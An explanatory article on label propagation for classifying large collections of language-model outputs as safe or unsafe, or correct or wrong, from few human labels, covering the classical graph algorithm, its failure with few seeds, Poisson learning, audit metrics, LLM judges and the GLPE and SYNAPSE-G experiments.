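# Label propagation for classifying large collections of language model outputs from few human annotations

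## How label propagation turns a few judgements into many labels

Label propagation is a family of machine-learning methods that use the similarity between items to extend labels from a few of them to many. People label a small part of a collection, and the method gives each remaining item the label of the items it most resembles, either directly or through a chain of similar items. The original algorithm, which Xiaojin Zhu and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2002, runs on a graph of similarities. Recent work on language models uses the name more loosely. In that work, the items are model outputs, such as answers to factual questions or replies to dangerous requests, and an evaluator wants each one labelled as correct or wrong, refusal or compliance, or safe or unsafe.

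Label propagation is needed when there are too few people to read every output. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) asked ten small language models the same 200 questions and collected 150 answers to each question from each model, 300,000 in total. Two doctoral students read 1,000 of them. At one answer a minute, one person would need 5,000 hours to read them all, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

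A seed label is one that a human or another trusted judge gives directly. A propagated label is one that a method assigned and nobody checked. Semi-supervised learning methods use both labelled and unlabelled items to decide the labels. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs* (Zhu, 2005) argues for these methods on the grounds that labelling takes expert time, while unlabelled data is plentiful and easy to collect. Graph-based label propagation is one such method, and the simplest to follow by hand.

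### From texts to a graph

The graph has one node for each output, labelled or not. To compare two outputs, an encoder first turns each text into an embedding, a vector that represents the text in such a way that similar texts lie close together. The encoder that Ricco and colleagues used produces vectors of 384 numbers. The edge between outputs i and j then carries a weight w_ij that grows with their similarity. A common choice is

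w_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / σ²)

where x_i and x_j are the two embeddings, ‖x_i − x_j‖ is the distance between them, and σ sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. With σ = 1, two texts at a distance of 0.47 get a weight of about 0.8, two texts at 0.96 get about 0.4, and two texts at a distance of 2 get 0.02, which is close to no connection at all. The value of σ is a real decision. When it approaches zero, as Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, pointed out in 2003, each output simply takes over the label of its nearest neighbour, and that works well only if the classes lie very far apart.

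Connecting every pair of outputs is infeasible for a large collection, since 300,000 outputs form about 45 billion pairs. The usual remedy is a k-nearest-neighbour graph, which joins two outputs only if one is among the k outputs most similar to the other. With k = 10, the same collection needs at most three million edges. *Label Propagation for Deep Semi-supervised Learning* (Iscen, Tolias and colleagues, 2019) uses this construction for images because the full matrix of weights is intractable at scale. Zhu observed that sparse graphs with a small k tend to perform better than fully connected ones, and suspected this was because they leave out many weak edges between items of different classes.

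Label propagation depends on the assumption that neighbours share labels. In *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues split this assumption into a local part (nearby points probably have the same label) and a global part (points in the same cluster, or along the same continuous structure, probably have the same label). The global part allows a label to spread to distant points. Zhu illustrates this with handwritten digits. Two images of a "2" can differ so much, pixel by pixel, that they aren't similar by any sensible measure, yet a path of intermediate 2s connects them, each close to the next. Propagation along this path can give both images the same label where direct comparison would fail, provided that the collection contains the images in between.

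With text, it also matters what makes two items similar. Zhu also built a graph of newsgroup posts about computer hardware, with edges based on shared vocabulary, and listed the nearest neighbours of a post about a monitor. The first four discuss the same monitor, mostly by quoting each other. The fifth is about something else and is linked to the original post because both contain the same author's signature. Embeddings of model outputs can go wrong in a similar way. An encoder that groups texts mainly by topic could place a refusal to explain lock-picking beside a full explanation of it. The algorithm takes the graph as given. Zhu called designing the graph "more of an art than science" and advised that it should express what the practitioner already knows about the domain.

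### Averaging, resetting and repeating

Give each output a score f_i between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for unsafe and 0 for safe. The seeds have scores of exactly 1 or 0, and the unlabelled outputs start anywhere, for instance at 0.5. The method of Zhu and Ghahramani, which Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2006), in *Label Propagation and Quadratic Criterion*, set beside its later relatives, then goes as follows:

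1. Replace every score with the weighted average of its neighbours' scores: f_i ← Σ_j w_ij f_j / Σ_j w_ij.
2. Reset the seeds to the labels that people gave them.
3. Repeat until the scores stop changing.

The reset keeps each seed's score at the value set by its human label. Without it, repeated averaging would dilute the few human judgements among the many unlabelled outputs. If there are more than two classes, each output has one score per class and the steps stay the same.

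For example, suppose four outputs, A, B, C and D, form a chain, with a weight of 0.8 between A and B, 0.4 between B and C, and 0.8 between C and D. A reader has marked A unsafe (1) and D safe (0), and B and C start at 0.5. Each round uses the scores from the round before, so in the first round B becomes (0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) / 1.2 = 0.83, and C becomes (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0) / 1.2 = 0.17.

| Round | A (seed) | B | C | D (seed) |
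|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, B gets the propagated label "unsafe" and C gets "safe". The boundary between the classes falls on the weakest edge of the chain. In general, scores tend to stay nearly level within a group of closely connected outputs and change where the connections are weak.

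### The closed form

The starting values have no influence on the result. Zhu proves this by showing that their contribution shrinks towards zero with every round, so the procedure has a single end point, and linear algebra gives it directly. Put the seeds first in the list of outputs. Write f_l for the scores of the seeds (l for labelled) and f_u for the scores of the unlabelled outputs. Let W_uu hold the weights among unlabelled outputs and W_ul the weights between unlabelled outputs and seeds, and let D_uu be the diagonal matrix with each unlabelled output's total edge weight. At the end point another round of averaging changes nothing, which means that D_uu f_u = W_uu f_u + W_ul f_l. Solving for f_u gives the formula that Zhu and colleagues published in 2003:

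f_u = (D_uu − W_uu)⁻¹ W_ul f_l

In the chain, D_uu − W_uu has the rows (1.2, −0.4) and (−0.4, 1.2), and W_ul f_l is (0.8, 0). Multiplying the inverse of that matrix by this vector gives (0.75, 0.25), as in the last line of the table.

Zhu and colleagues derived the same formula in a different way. They kept the seeds' scores fixed and chose the other scores to minimize the sum of w_ij (f_i − f_j)² over all edges. A large difference in score across a heavy edge adds a lot to this sum. In the chain, scores of 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C give a sum of 0.2. If B scored 1 and C scored 0, the whole difference would fall on the middle edge and the sum would be 0.4.

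The scores are easier to interpret as probabilities in a random walk. The walk starts at an unlabelled output and steps from neighbour to neighbour, choosing each edge with a probability proportional to its weight, until it reaches a seed. The output's score is the probability that this seed has the label 1. From B the walk goes to A with probability 2/3 and to C with probability 1/3. From C it returns to B with probability 1/3, and otherwise ends at D. The chance of ending at A is therefore 2/3 + (1/9)(2/3) + (1/9)²(2/3) and so on, which adds up to 0.75. So the score measures the output's position relative to the seeds in the graph. It matches the probability that the output is unsafe only to the extent that the graph tracks safety, which the calculation doesn't test.

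Every connected part of the graph needs at least one seed, because a walk that starts in a part without seeds never ends, and the matrix in the formula then has no inverse. The iterative version still runs, but outputs that started at 0.5 stay there, and the rule "unsafe if above 0.5" classifies them all as safe. An unforeseen kind of bad output would therefore be labelled safe if it formed a cluster with no connection to anything the annotators read. The seeds must also include both classes. If the reader in the example had labelled A and not D, every walk would end at A, and all four outputs would be classified as unsafe.

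Resetting the seeds in every round also treats the human labels as free of error, which they rarely are. In Ricco and colleagues' study, the two annotators disagreed on about 12 of the 200 answers they had both read. In 2004, Zhou and colleagues published a version that lets a seed's score change. It updates the scores with F ← αSF + (1 − α)Y, where Y holds the original labels and S = D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2) is the weight matrix rescaled by each node's total weight. The parameter α, which was 0.99 in their experiments, sets how much weight the neighbours get relative to the original label. The scores converge to (1 − α)(I − αS)⁻¹Y, where I is the identity matrix, and a seed surrounded by many outputs with the opposite label can end up with that label.

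Turning scores into labels requires a cut-off. Zhu and colleagues found that the natural choice, 0.5, tends to give one class far too many items on real data, where classes overlap, and that the imbalance becomes severe when there are very few seeds. They corrected for it by rescaling the scores so that the totals for the two classes match the proportions the user expects, which depends on having a good estimate of those proportions. This is a problem for an evaluator who wants to find out how often a model misbehaves, because those proportions are what they are trying to estimate.

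Label propagation needs little computation by the standards of the field. The inverse matrix in the closed form is too large to store for a big collection, so Iscen and colleagues solve the equivalent system of linear equations with a standard iterative method that uses only the sparse graph. *Self-supervised Semi-supervised Learning for Data Labeling and Quality Evaluation* (2021) uses the average-and-reset procedure on a nearest-neighbour graph to help people label data. The paper argues for this approach because rerunning propagation when annotators add labels is much faster than retraining a neural network.

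### Three procedures under one name

Papers on language models use the word "propagation" for procedures that differ in whether the unlabelled outputs help determine the labels, and in what happens to the labels afterwards.

In the graph procedure described so far, the unlabelled outputs affect the scores. Removing B from the chain cuts C's only connection to A, so C's score drops from 0.25 to 0 although C and both seeds are unchanged. Zhu shows the benefit of unlabelled points on an artificial data set of three narrow parallel bands, with 3 labelled points and 178 unlabelled ones. Propagation gives each band a single label, whereas copying the label of the nearest seed gives points in the same band different labels.

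Other researchers fit a classifier to the seeds alone and apply it to everything else. Ricco and colleagues do this in what they call supervised label propagation. They use the seeds to find the direction in embedding space that best separates correct answers from wrong ones, and classify each remaining answer by its position along that direction. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) fit a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text. They train the probe on at most 500 pairs of responses for which people have marked the better one, then use it to label up to 50,000 more pairs. Neither method builds a graph, and the other unlabelled outputs don't affect the label an output gets, so strictly this is ordinary supervised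 learning with a small training set. A new output can be labelled at once, whereas the graph method labels a fixed collection, although Bengio and colleagues found a shortcut that places a new item in an existing graph without solving the whole system again. But the classifier can't benefit from the shape of the unlabelled data as the graph method can, so evidence that one approach works is not evidence that the other does.

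Propagated labels can also serve as training data for another model, and are then usually called pseudo-labels. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) defines these as labels that come from a model's outputs and are then treated as labelled samples during training. In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025), for example, an algorithm matches unlabelled answers to typical representations of the truthful and hallucinated classes, and the answers it classifies with confidence join the training set of a hallucination detector.

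A model can be trained on pseudo-labels from either a classifier or a graph. Galatolo and Beloucif use pseudo-labels from a classifier to train a language model on the preferences. Iscen and colleagues build a graph from the embeddings of the network they are training, propagate labels through it, train the network on the resulting pseudo-labels, and rebuild the graph from the improved embeddings. They weight each pseudo-label by its certainty, 1 − H/log c, where H is the entropy of the scores (a measure of how evenly they are spread over the classes) and c is the number of classes. Output B in the chain, with scores of 0.75 and 0.25, would count for 0.19 of a human label.

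When pseudo-labels are used to train a model, authors mostly report how well the model performs, which doesn't show an evaluator how accurate the labels are. The model can perform well even if many labels are wrong, because it can average over the noise. The probe of Galatolo and Beloucif mislabels roughly four pairs in ten on one of their data sets, yet they find that training on its labels beats training on the 500 human judgements alone. A safety evaluator who wants to know which outputs are unsafe, or how many, uses the labels themselves, errors included. Repeated rounds of training can also reinforce an early mistake, a risk Zhu noted for the older practice of letting a classifier learn from its own most confident predictions.

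### Measuring the quality of propagated labels

To find out how good propagated labels are, someone has to compare them with true ones. The clean way to do so is an audit sample, a random sample of outputs that humans label, that stays out of the propagation and serves only to measure its errors. Suppose that an audit sample of 1,000 outputs gives these counts:

| | Human label: unsafe | Human label: safe | Total |
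|---|---|---|---|
| Propagated label: unsafe | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Propagated label: safe | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of outputs in the class of interest, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of outputs marked unsafe that are unsafe, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of the truly unsafe outputs that the method found, here 80 of 100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a method cannot get a high F1 by marking everything as unsafe, which gives perfect recall but poor precision, or by marking only one blatant case, which gives perfect precision but hardly any recall.

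Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is 94% in the same table. This looks much better than 0.73, but it is only four percentage points above the majority baseline, the accuracy of a rule that gives every item the most common label. Here, that rule calls all 1,000 outputs safe, so it is right 90% of the time but finds no unsafe outputs.

F1 can also make a method look better than it is unless the reader knows which class it refers to. For the safe class, the method in the table has an F1 of 0.97. A rule that calls everything safe has a precision of 90% and a recall of 100% for that class, which gives an F1 of 0.95. A paper could report 0.97 for the method, which is barely better than that rule's score, or 0.73 for the same labels by using the unsafe class. Readers need both the class and the prevalence to interpret an F1 score. The counts also show that counting propagated labels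 gives a biased estimate of prevalence, since the method marks 12% of the outputs as unsafe when 10% are.

### The language model as judge

The main alternative to label propagation is an LLM judge, a language model that follows instructions to label each output. It needs no seeds or graph, can apply a written definition of the class, and can cover a very large collection. Ricco and colleagues labelled their answers this way, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and used the 1,000 answers that the students read to check it. The judge's labels matched the final human labels in 87.9% of cases, while the two students agreed with each other on 94% of the answers that both had read.

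Galatolo and Beloucif argue that propagation is useful even when a judge model could read every output, because some labels have no good judge. This is especially true of subjective preferences and of groups whose tastes differ from those the judge's developers trained into it. They tested judges of several sizes on pairs of responses, where guessing is right half the time. The largest, Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters, picked the response marked as better in 89.9% of pairs in one data set and 47.2% in another. The second data set is noisy, with human annotators agreeing only about 63% of the time, but the judge still did no better on it than guessing. A judge that does well on one task can be useless on another, and finding out whether it is requires human labels.

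Ricco and colleagues tested a combination of the two approaches, in which a judge labels the seeds and propagation labels the rest. This avoids most of the calls to the judge, but the propagated labels repeat the judge's mistakes, and comparing them with more of the judge's own labels will not reveal those mistakes.

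## Why the classical algorithm fails with very few labels

Adding unlabelled outputs can make the average-and-reset procedure work worse, even though they fill in the paths along which labels travel. Nadler, Srebro and Zhou proved this in *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian* (2009). If the number of seeds stays fixed while the number of unlabelled points grows without limit, the scores become almost the same everywhere, except for a narrow spike at each seed, where the score jumps to the human label. The result holds for data in two or more dimensions, which covers any realistic embedding.

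### Flat scores with spikes

As points accumulate and σ shrinks, the sum of w_ij (f_i − f_j)² that the algorithm minimizes, suitably rescaled, approaches an integral:

J(f) = ∫ ‖∇f(x)‖² p(x)² dx

Here p(x) is the density of points around x, and ∇f is the slope of the score. Suppose one seed has the label 0 and another has the label 1. Consider a score that equals 1 everywhere except inside a small ball of radius r around the first seed, where it rises linearly from 0 at the center to 1 at the edge. The slope inside the ball is 1/r, so its square is 1/r², and the volume of the ball is proportional to r^d in d dimensions. The quantity being minimized is therefore proportional to r^(d−2). In three or more dimensions, it goes to zero as the ball shrinks, so minimizing it gives a score that matches both labels but is constant almost everywhere else. In two dimensions, a slightly different curve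 has the same effect. A narrow spike is worse than a gradual change only in one dimension, and even there the method fails if σ stays fixed as points accumulate. Nadler and colleagues add that penalizing departures from the human labels, instead of forbidding them, doesn't help, since the spikes match the labels exactly.

The random walk gives the same result more intuitively. With few seeds in a huge graph, the walk that determines an output's score wanders for so long that it forgets where it started, and its chance of being at any given node depends only on that node's total edge weight. As Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe (2020), in *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates*, write, nearly every output then gets the score

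ȳ_w = Σ_j d_j y_j / Σ_j d_j

where the sums run over the seeds, y_j is a seed's label and d_j is its total edge weight. This number depends on how well connected the seeds happen to be.

The four-output chain from the previous section shows how the labels go wrong. Let B and C each stand for a large group of outputs, so tightly connected that all members share one score, and let D's edge have weight 0.4 while A's stays at 0.8. If the two groups touch, collecting more outputs multiplies the edges between them, but on a nearest-neighbour graph each seed keeps about as many edges as before.

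| Total weight between B and C | Score of B | Score of C | Labels with a cut-off at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.800 | 0.400 | B unsafe, C safe |
| 4 | 0.688 | 0.625 | both unsafe |
| 40 | 0.669 | 0.662 | both unsafe |

Both scores approach 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.667. If D were the better connected seed, the scores would approach 0.333 and every unlabelled output would be classified as safe. An evaluator could therefore report a failure rate near 100% or near zero, depending on which outputs the annotators happened to read.

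When the seeds are evenly matched, the common score is close to 0.5 and tiny differences between scores determine the labels. Nadler and colleagues simulated 3,000 points from two bell-shaped clusters in the plane, with two seeds in each. A cut-off halfway between the two labels misclassified 45% of the points, compared with 50% for random guessing. They also ran the iterative version for 1,000 rounds and got an error of 17.1%, but the scores had not yet converged, so the labels can depend on the number of rounds.

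The order of the scores still separated the classes much better than the halfway cut-off did. In a second simulation, with 20 dimensions and one seed per class, the error at the halfway cut-off rose as the number of unlabelled points grew, while the error at the best cut-off fell slightly. Finding the best cut-off requires either true labels or known class sizes, and Nadler and colleagues could not explain why a good cut-off still existed.

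### How many seeds are enough

The flattening depends on the number of seeds relative to the size and reach of the graph. Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe found where it sets in for graphs that join points within a distance of about ε. Let β be the share of points with a human label. A random walk needs about 1/β steps to meet a seed. Because N steps of length ε typically take a walk about ε√N from its start, it meets the seed about ε/√β away. The method works when β is well above ε², because this distance is then small compared with the whole data set and the score averages labels from the neighbourhood. It degenerates when β is well below ε², because the score then averages labels from everywhere.

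On a nearest-neighbour graph, ε shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of outputs and d is the number of dimensions their embeddings effectively fill. By a rough calculation, the number of seeds then has to grow at least as fast as n^(1−2/d). In ten dimensions, a collection ten times as large needs about six times as many seeds. The proofs don't cover nearest-neighbour graphs, though Calder and colleagues expect the result to carry over. Nobody knows d in advance for a given set of outputs.

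In an experiment on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, going from one to two labels per digit reduced the error only slightly. Between 4 and 16 labels per digit, the error fell roughly in proportion to the number of labels, and above 64 the gains were small again.

General guarantees of accuracy are of little help to an evaluator. *Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning through the Lens of Safety* (Sheshadri, Saha and colleagues, 2021) derives one for a simplified version of label propagation with two classes of equal size. It depends on p − q, where p is the probability of an edge between two items of the same class and q is the probability of an edge between items of different classes. For 300,000 outputs and 90% accuracy, p − q must be at least about 0.042. Each output would then have more than 6,000 neighbours of its own class, while a nearest-neighbour graph with k =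 10 has at most 20 neighbours per output on average. Propagation may still work on such a sparse graph, but the guarantee does not cover it.

### Poisson learning

*Poisson Learning* (Calder, Cook and colleagues, 2020) explains why a good cut-off still exists. With one labelled image per digit on MNIST, the classical method was right about 16% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Subtracting the constant ȳ_w from the scores, class by class, and giving each image the class with the largest remainder raised accuracy to 85.9%. The original scores already contained the information, but a shift common to nearly all images obscured it. In the last row of the chain example, subtracting 0.667 leaves B at +0.002 and C at −0.004, which gives the right labels.

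Their own method removes the shift by changing what happens at the seeds. It solves

Σ_j w_ij (u_i − u_j) = y_i − ȳ if i is a seed, and 0 otherwise

where u_i is the new score and ȳ is the plain average of the seed labels. The solution is fixed by requiring Σ_i d_i u_i = 0. For an unlabelled output the equation is still the old averaging rule. A seed no longer has a fixed score. It acts as a source or a sink, and the equation sets how far its score lies above or below those of its neighbours. With several classes, an output gets the class with the highest score.

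In the chain, A is a source of 0.5 and D is a sink of 0.5. The same flow passes through all three links, so the score drops by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 from A to B, by 0.5/40 = 0.0125 from B to C, and by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 from C to D. If the two groups are equally large, centring puts B at about +0.006 and C at about −0.006. The scores are still largest in magnitude at the seeds, at 0.63 for A and −1.26 for D, but B and C now fall on either side of zero, so the small drop between them decides their labels.

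In terms of random walks, Poisson learning starts walks at the seeds, and each walk carries its seed's label minus the average label. An output's score is the sum of these values over all visits to it, divided by its total edge weight. Early visits are informative because they come mostly from nearby seeds. Later, the walks have spread over the whole graph and their values cancel out, so only the early visits affect the score.

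Calder and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST, FashionMNIST (images of clothing) and Cifar-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles), which each have ten classes. They built the graphs from learned image features with k = 10 and averaged the results over 100 random choices of seeds. The nearest-seed rule in the table gives each point the label of the seed closest to it along the graph.

| Accuracy (%) by labels per class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
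|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, classical | 16.1 | 28.2 | 42.0 | 57.8 | 69.5 |
| MNIST, nearest seed | 55.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 | 72.1 | 74.1 |
| MNIST, Poisson | 90.2 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| FashionMNIST, classical | 18.4 | 32.5 | 44.0 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| FashionMNIST, nearest seed | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| FashionMNIST, Poisson | 60.8 | 66.1 | 69.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| Cifar-10, classical | 10.4 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 12.9 | 14.1 |
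| Cifar-10, nearest seed | 31.4 | 35.3 | 37.3 | 39.0 | 40.3 |
| Cifar-10, Poisson | 40.7 | 46.5 | 49.9 | 52.3 | 53.8 |

The classical method loses to the nearest-seed rule in every column. It recovers with more labels, but the number it needs varies a great deal. On MNIST it reached about 95% with 16 labels per class, or 0.23% of the images. On Cifar-10, with 20 labels per class, or 0.33%, it reached only 38.6%, while the nearest-seed rule reached 46.7%. An evaluator who reads 1,000 of 300,000 outputs also labels 0.33% of them, but can't tell from that percentage alone whether their case is more like MNIST or Cifar-10.

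The version by Zhou and colleagues, which lets a seed's score change, is an intermediate case. It weights a walk of t steps by α^t, so very long walks contribute little. A closely related random-walk method in the comparison reached 66.4% on MNIST with one label per class.

The evidence for Poisson learning comes from data with classes of equal or nearly equal size, but unsafe outputs are usually rare. Calder and colleagues correct for unequal classes by multiplying each class's score by a positive factor based on its true share. This has no effect with only two classes, because the two scores are always each other's negative and a positive factor can't change which one is larger. Their more accurate variant, PoissonMBO, reached 96.5% on MNIST with one label per class, but the experiments used the true class sizes, which someone measuring a failure rate doesn't have. *Semi-supervised Learning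 on Large Graphs* (2022) questions the method's novelty, describing it as the older approach with a particular choice of threshold. That fits the finding that subtracting a constant produces most of the gain.

### Later tests

Research on the problem has continued, mostly with modest gains. For instance, *Optimizing Classification of Infrequent Labels by Reducing Variability in Label Distribution* (2025) reports 61.3% for its variant of Poisson learning on FashionMNIST with one label per class, against 60.4% for the original. *Robust Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning via p-Conductances* (2025) addresses a different weakness, wrong seed labels, which do more harm when there are fewer seeds.

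*Follow the Geometry, Not the Model* (David and Weinshall, 2026) is the most useful recent comparison for an evaluator, because every method in its main test uses the same ready-made embeddings. With one label per class on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images, the classical method reached 29.4%, the same score as a small neural network trained on the labelled images alone. Copying the label of the nearest seed gave 31.0%, Poisson learning 38.6%, and the paper's own method, which also spreads labels between neighbours, 39.2%. With four labels per class, the classical method (47.7%) scored higher than the nearest-seed rule (43.4%) and was close to Poisson learning (50.1%). The collapse is much milder than in the 2020 experiments, perhaps partly because one label per class means 100 seeds on CIFAR-100 and only 10 in those experiments.

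The choice of embedding mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. With one label per class, Poisson learning scored 4.5% on the weakest embeddings David and Weinshall tried and 69.8% on the strongest, which came from an encoder trained on 142 million other images. On the strongest embeddings, the classical algorithm scored 57.1%, still slightly below the nearest-seed rule's 58.4%.

All of these experiments use images or, in a few cases, citation networks. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the classical algorithm and Poisson learning on text embeddings. A related paper, *Text2Graph* (2025), turns documents into a graph, has a language model label some of them and extends those labels to the rest. But it extends them with a trained graph model, so its results don't show whether the classical algorithm's scores flatten out on text.

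However, the mathematics doesn't depend on what the points represent, so the risk applies to collections of model outputs too. An evaluator who labels 100 outputs, propagates those labels through a collection of 10,000, and then adds another 290,000 outputs without labelling any more may end up with worse labels than before. Two quick checks can reveal this problem. If nearly all unlabelled outputs have almost the same score, their labels depend mainly on the cut-off. If the graph method does no better than the nearest-seed rule on an audit sample, the graph isn't improving the labels.

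Classifiers fitted to the seeds alone, such as the linear probe of Galatolo and Beloucif or the supervised label propagation of Ricco and colleagues, don't have this problem, because they classify each output without using the other unlabelled ones. Such a classifier can still be poor when seeds are scarce, as the 29.4% on CIFAR-100 shows, but adding unlabelled outputs can't make it worse unless it then trains on its own pseudo-labels. FreeMatch, which trains on its most confident predictions, reached only 9.8% with the same number of labels in David and Weinshall's comparison, although it also had to learn its own image features.

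## Finding rare kinds of text: two experiments

Harmful outputs are often rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 times, a random sample of 300 answers contains none about three times out of four, and propagation then has no unsafe example to start from. Researchers have tried two solutions. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2024), in *Leveraging the Structure of Pre-trained Embeddings to Minimize Annotation Effort*, labelled random samples just large enough to contain some rare texts and spread those labels to similar texts. Tavakkol, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SYNAPSE-G*, had a language model write the first rare examples and used them to search for real ones. The texts in these experiments were mostly news articles, film reviews and online comments, and the rare class was a topic, a sentiment or a kind of abuse. Neither experiment classified model outputs for safety.

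### Training on propagated labels

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni's method, GLPE (graph label propagation over pre-trained embeddings), uses embeddings from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. GLPE weights the link between each unlabelled text and each seed much as the original algorithm does, but measures distance by the angle between their embeddings. A text's score for a class is its average weight to the seeds of that class.

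This graph has edges only between seeds and unlabelled texts, so labels can't spread through chains of intermediate texts. But the scores can't flatten out either, because a random walk can't wander from one unlabelled text to another. The method is also fast. GLPE's propagation step took 25 milliseconds for 160,000 Wikipedia comments, compared with about a minute for the classical average-and-reset procedure. A second version, iGLPE, lets labels spread through chains again by adding 100 pseudo-labels at a time and using them as seeds in the next step.

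GLPE labels only the 4,000 texts with the highest scores, split between the classes in the same proportions as the seeds. If 10 of 100 seeds are positive, the top 400 texts for the positive class become positives and the top 3,600 for the negative class become negatives. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni then trained a BERT classifier on the seeds and these pseudo-labels, and tested it on separate texts.

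Three of their datasets have a rare class. World news makes up 10% of a pool of 15,000 articles from AG News, and toxic comments make up 9.6% of the 160,000 Wikipedia comments and 8% of the 1.9 million comments in Civil Comments. The annotation budgets were 100 and 200 labels. Each score below is the area under the precision-recall curve for the rare class, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking of the test texts scores 100%, and a random ranking scores about the rare class's prevalence, here 8% to 10%.

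| Score (%), with 100 / 200 labels | AG News | Wikipedia | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on seeds alone | 31.8 / 73.8 | 37.5 / 44.8 | 9.3 / 8.4 |
| Self-training | 51.9 / 50.6 | 33.2 / 45.2 | 7.6 / 8.5 |
| Classical propagation | 78.3 / 83.1 | 17.5 / 14.4 | 19.7 / 8.7 |
| Nearest neighbours in embedding space | 82.1 / 82.3 | 48.4 / 50.4 | 16.8 / 20.8 |
| GLPE | 82.9 / 83.8 | 54.3 / 62.3 | 20.7 / 28.5 |
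| iGLPE | 82.4 / 83.9 | 60.3 / 64.2 | 14.6 / 18.6 |

GLPE did better on all three datasets than self-training, in which a classifier repeatedly adds its own confident predictions to its training set. GLPE's results also varied less between runs on AG News and the Wikipedia comments, but more on Civil Comments. Most of the gain on AG News came from the embeddings, since a nearest-neighbour classifier that used them directly did almost as well as GLPE. On TREC, a set of questions in six categories, GLPE with 200 labels was slightly less accurate (54.2%) than BERT trained on the seeds alone (56.0%).

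Classical propagation did well on AG News but badly on the Wikipedia comments, where it scored less than half as high as BERT trained on the seeds alone. The Wikipedia pool is about ten times as large, with the same number of seeds, so one would expect this result if the scores had flattened out. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pool size, though, since toxicity may be harder to recognize than world news.

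With 100 seeds, both self-training and classical propagation gave 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments the wrong pseudo-label. That is exactly the share of toxic comments, so neither method beat the majority baseline. GLPE mislabelled about eight (0.2%) of the 4,000 comments it labelled. Even if all eight were among the comments it marked as toxic, at least 97% of those marks were correct. However, it marked only about 400 comments as toxic, while the pool contained roughly 15,000 toxic comments. GLPE achieved its low error rate by labelling only the clearest cases, which suits someone who needs training data but not someone who wants to find every toxic comment.

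On Civil Comments the error was 5.6%, or about 224 wrong labels, while GLPE marked only about 320 comments as toxic. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni don't split the errors by class. If more than about 160 of the errors were among the comments marked as toxic, most of those labels were wrong, and the overall error rate wouldn't show this.

### Choosing diverse seeds

Besides sampling texts at random for people to label, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni also chose them by clustering. They grouped the embeddings into one cluster for each text they planned to label, and labelled the text closest to the center of each cluster. In another variant, they built a tree of clusters and labelled more texts in branches where the first labels disagreed. Seeds spread over the whole collection should produce more informative pseudo-labels than seeds that happen to lie close together.

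Choosing diverse seeds made less difference than the researchers expected. Once they added propagation, the choice of seeds had little effect at most budgets. Diverse seeds clearly helped only on AG News and the Wikipedia comments, and only at the smallest budgets (the learning curves start at 10 labels). GLPE uses the seeds to estimate how common each class is, and diverse seeds may bias that estimate, whereas a random sample would not.

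The experiment is dated. Its main encoder is from 2018, and replacing it with embeddings from Llama 2, a much larger model from 2023, raised accuracy on a hard set of medical abstracts from 15.3% to 24.5% with 100 labels. The comparison also doesn't include an LLM judge, which most evaluators would try first today.

More importantly, 8% to 10% is not very rare. At a prevalence of 1%, more than a third of random samples of 100 texts would contain no positives, leaving GLPE with no positive labels to propagate.

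### Using propagation to choose what to check

SYNAPSE-G, which Tavakkol and colleagues developed at Google, starts without any labelled real texts. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes examples of the rare class, and an algorithm picks a varied subset of them as seeds.
2. An encoder embeds the synthetic seeds and the real texts together, and a graph connects similar ones.
3. Propagation gives each real text a score, and the texts with the highest scores become candidates.
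4. A human or a language model checks the candidates. The checked labels become new seeds, and propagation runs again.
5. The checked texts serve as training data for a classifier.

The number of candidates in each round is 100 divided by the precision of the previous round, so each round should find about 100 new positives. For example, if one in four candidates was positive in the last round, the next round has 400 candidates.

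In the first round, all the seeds are positive, so running average-and-reset to its limit would give every text connected to a seed a score of 1. Tavakkol and colleagues instead stop after a fixed number of steps. If the unlabelled texts start at 0, a text's score is the chance that a random walk from it reaches a seed within that many steps, so texts closer to the seeds still score higher. From the second round on, candidates found to be negative act as negative seeds.

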